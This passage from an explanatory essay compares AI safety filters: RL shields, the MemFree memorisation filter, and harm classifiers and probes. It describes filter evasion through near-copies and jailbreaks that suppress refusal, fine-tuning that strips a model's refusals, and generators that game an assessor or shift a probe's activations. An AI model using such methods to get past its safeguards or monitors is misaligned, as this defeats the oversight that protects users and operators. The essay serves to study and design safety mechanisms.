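Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent can't break the rule if the description of the environment is correct. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some environment the description allows, that action creates a risk of violation that the agent can't later remove.

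They tested shields on several simulated tasks. In a driving task, an agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when the submarine should surface, without reducing the agent's score.

A shield can act before the agent, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after the agent, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Only the first kind is purely inhibitory. With the second, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions because the shield keeps correcting them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

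A correct shield has a real advantage over the monitors in the earlier training experiments, because it leaves no gap for training to find.

But the proof holds only if the description of the environment is correct. If a second pipe started filling the tank, the limit of 93 litres would be wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that designers seldom know the relevant dynamics in practice. Its method estimates them from samples and builds a shield that is safe for every plausible value. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the shield now relies partly on learned estimates.

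### A perfect filter for an imperfect rule

A filter can also enforce its rule perfectly and still fail at its purpose. Language models sometimes repeat private or copyrighted passages from their training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter called MemFree that makes exact copying impossible.

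Before the model writes each token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list taken from the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The list is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports a match for a sequence that isn't on the list but never misses one that is. In the main experiments, the list contained sequences that occurred at least ten times in an 800-gigabyte dataset, and it took up 1.6 gigabytes.

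Near-copies still got through the filter. When the filter removes the exact next word, the most likely remaining option is often a variant, such as "&" for "and", and the model then continues the memorised passage. A 50-token passage with one token changed in every ten can satisfy the rule even though 90% of it is copied.

Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. Superficial changes in style got memorised code past the filter, sometimes when no one was trying to evade it. In the models they tested without a filter, they found up to twice as much memorised text when they counted near-copies as well as exact ones.

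MemFree made the model's continuations much less similar to the originals, especially for passages that appeared many times in the training data. But no sequence length would make its rule equivalent to "don't copy", because shorter sequences would block common phrases and longer ones would let more copied text through.

A broader rule has to define what counts as a copy. To count near-copies, the researchers used a standard measure of overlap between texts, with a threshold they chose by looking at examples. They warn that this method probably misses some near-copies and counts some texts that aren't. A filter that uses such a rule has a score, a threshold and both kinds of error, just like a classifier.

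### Every veto has to recognise its target

The main argument against a difference in kind is that any filter that blocks some outputs and passes others needs a recogniser to tell them apart. For a word list, the recogniser checks for an exact match. For a shield, it checks whether the next state is outside W. For a filter on dangerous instructions, nobody can write down a complete list or formula, so the recogniser has to learn from examples, and the filter makes an error whenever the recogniser does.

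A filter can misapply a rule even when the rule is written in plain language. Anthropic's constitution for chemical weapons is written out, but a learned classifier enforces it. Errors can enter when a model writes the training examples and again when the classifier learns from them. Even a precise rule, such as one against programs that delete files, may be impossible to enforce exactly.

The same recogniser, such as a probe, can also help stop answers or supply rewards during training, depending on how developers connect it to the rest of the system.

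Minsky's account also supports this side of the argument, since he described censors as learners. But he also thought some inhibition could work with very little understanding. He imagined a mind in two parts, where an A-brain deals with the world and a B-brain watches only the A-brain. The B-brain could stop the A-brain from repeating itself even if it didn't know what the A-brain's activity meant. AI operators use rules like this when they cap retries or review accounts that trigger many refusals. Such rules are easy to state exactly, but operators can't use them to judge whether a single answer is dangerous.

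### Recognition and refusal inside a language model

Even if a veto always needs a recogniser, the two could be separate parts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this separation inside three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Chat software adds a few special tokens after the user's request to mark where it ends. The researchers compared the model's activations at the last token of the request with those at the last special token. The activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and mainly by whether the model was going to refuse at the second. Removing the special tokens cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and by smaller amounts in the other two models.

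For each position, the researchers subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, which gave them one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either direction to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, they asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No".

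For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect how the model assesses the request, and the refusal direction mostly affects whether it refuses. Artificially changing activations may put a model into states it rarely reaches on its own, so this is better evidence that the two can be separated than of how they normally interact.

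The harmfulness directions also varied more across kinds of risk than the refusal directions did. We would expect this if a model had several recognisers connected to a shared way of refusing.

A model's harmfulness signal and its refusal behavior can fail independently. The models refused some harmless requests even though the activations for those requests were on the harmless side, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the request still registered as harmful. Persuasive jailbreaks sometimes changed the harmfulness signal as well.

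Zhao and colleagues turned the signal into a filter called Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activations are closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones. Each cell in the table gives the share of requests that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the share for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
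|---|---|---|---|
| Successful persuasive jailbreaks | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks using templates | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Plain harmful requests the model had accepted | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless requests the model had refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

Latent Guard did better in most of these comparisons, so the models often contained information about harm that their refusals didn't use. It still missed between 25% and 58% of the persuasive jailbreaks. Connecting recognition more directly to the veto would fix some failures, but not those where the recogniser is wrong.

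Training the models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests made them accept such requests but barely changed the harmfulness signal. This suggests that training could remove a model's veto on harmful requests without removing its ability to recognise them. The experiment used a narrow kind of training on small models, so the result might differ for larger models or longer training.

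### Evidence and arguments from the human mind

People seem to check their words before saying them. In experiments published in the early 1980s, the psychologist Michael Motley and colleagues had people read word pairs aloud in conditions that encouraged them to swap the first sounds. People made fewer slips when the swap would have produced something obscene. Even when they read these pairs correctly, their skin response, a sign of emotional arousal, was higher than for neutral pairs.

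Motley and colleagues concluded that speakers sometimes form the obscene phrase silently and stop it before it comes out. In Minsky's terms, this is a suppressor. The skin response alone is weaker evidence, since a reader might react just from noticing the possible slip. In either case, people have to learn which words are taboo, so the experiments aren't an example of a veto without a learned recogniser.

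Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues that the brain needs separate systems for generating thoughts and assessing them. The generator searches for plans that will score well, and the assessor estimates how good each plan is. Both benefit from learning, but they need different training signals. If the generator's learning process could also change the assessor, the easiest way to get a high score would be to make the assessor rate every plan highly.

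This is a good argument for training the two separately, and it fits the experiments in which generators learned to shift the activations that a probe was reading. But it doesn't show that the assessor is a different kind of mechanism. Byrnes's assessor is also learned, and it isn't purely inhibitory, because it promotes good plans as well as suppressing bad ones.

Byrnes has also rejected the idea that a language model is like a thought generator with no assessor. Models train on text that people's inhibitions have already filtered, so they learn to imitate the combined result of generating and filtering. This means a generator can reproduce some effects of a filter without containing a separate one, as a model retrained on accepted answers does.

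### The differences that remain

The table compares several of these components by what they can do, where their rules come from and what an operator can know about them in advance.

| | What it can do | Source of its rule | What an operator can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Block an answer | People write it | No listed word passes |
| MemFree | Rule out the next token | Software compiles it from training data | No listed ten-token sequence appears |
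| Shield placed before an agent | Rule out actions | Software derives it from a formal rule | The rule holds if the description of the environment is correct |
| Harm classifier or probe used as a filter | Block an answer | It learns from examples | Error rates measured in tests |
| Critic | Object to an answer and suggest changes | It usually learns from examples | Error rates measured in tests |

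Filters differ most in reliability according to whether their rules are specified or learned. A shield and a harm classifier can both be purely inhibitory, but only the shield comes with a proof. A classifier that reads the generator's activations instead of the finished text has different information and may be faster, but its errors still have to be measured.

The power to veto matters because it limits what a faulty component can do. If retries are limited, a broken veto can block harmless answers or fail to block harmful ones, but it can't insert a mistake into a good answer. The experiments on self-correction showed that a faulty critic can introduce such mistakes.

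An operator can use both kinds of rule on the same task. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. Nobody can define exactly what makes an invoice look fraudulent, so a learned classifier can judge that, while the payment software enforces limits of £100 per invoice and ten payments a day. If the classifier misses every fraud, the company can lose at most £1,000 a day.
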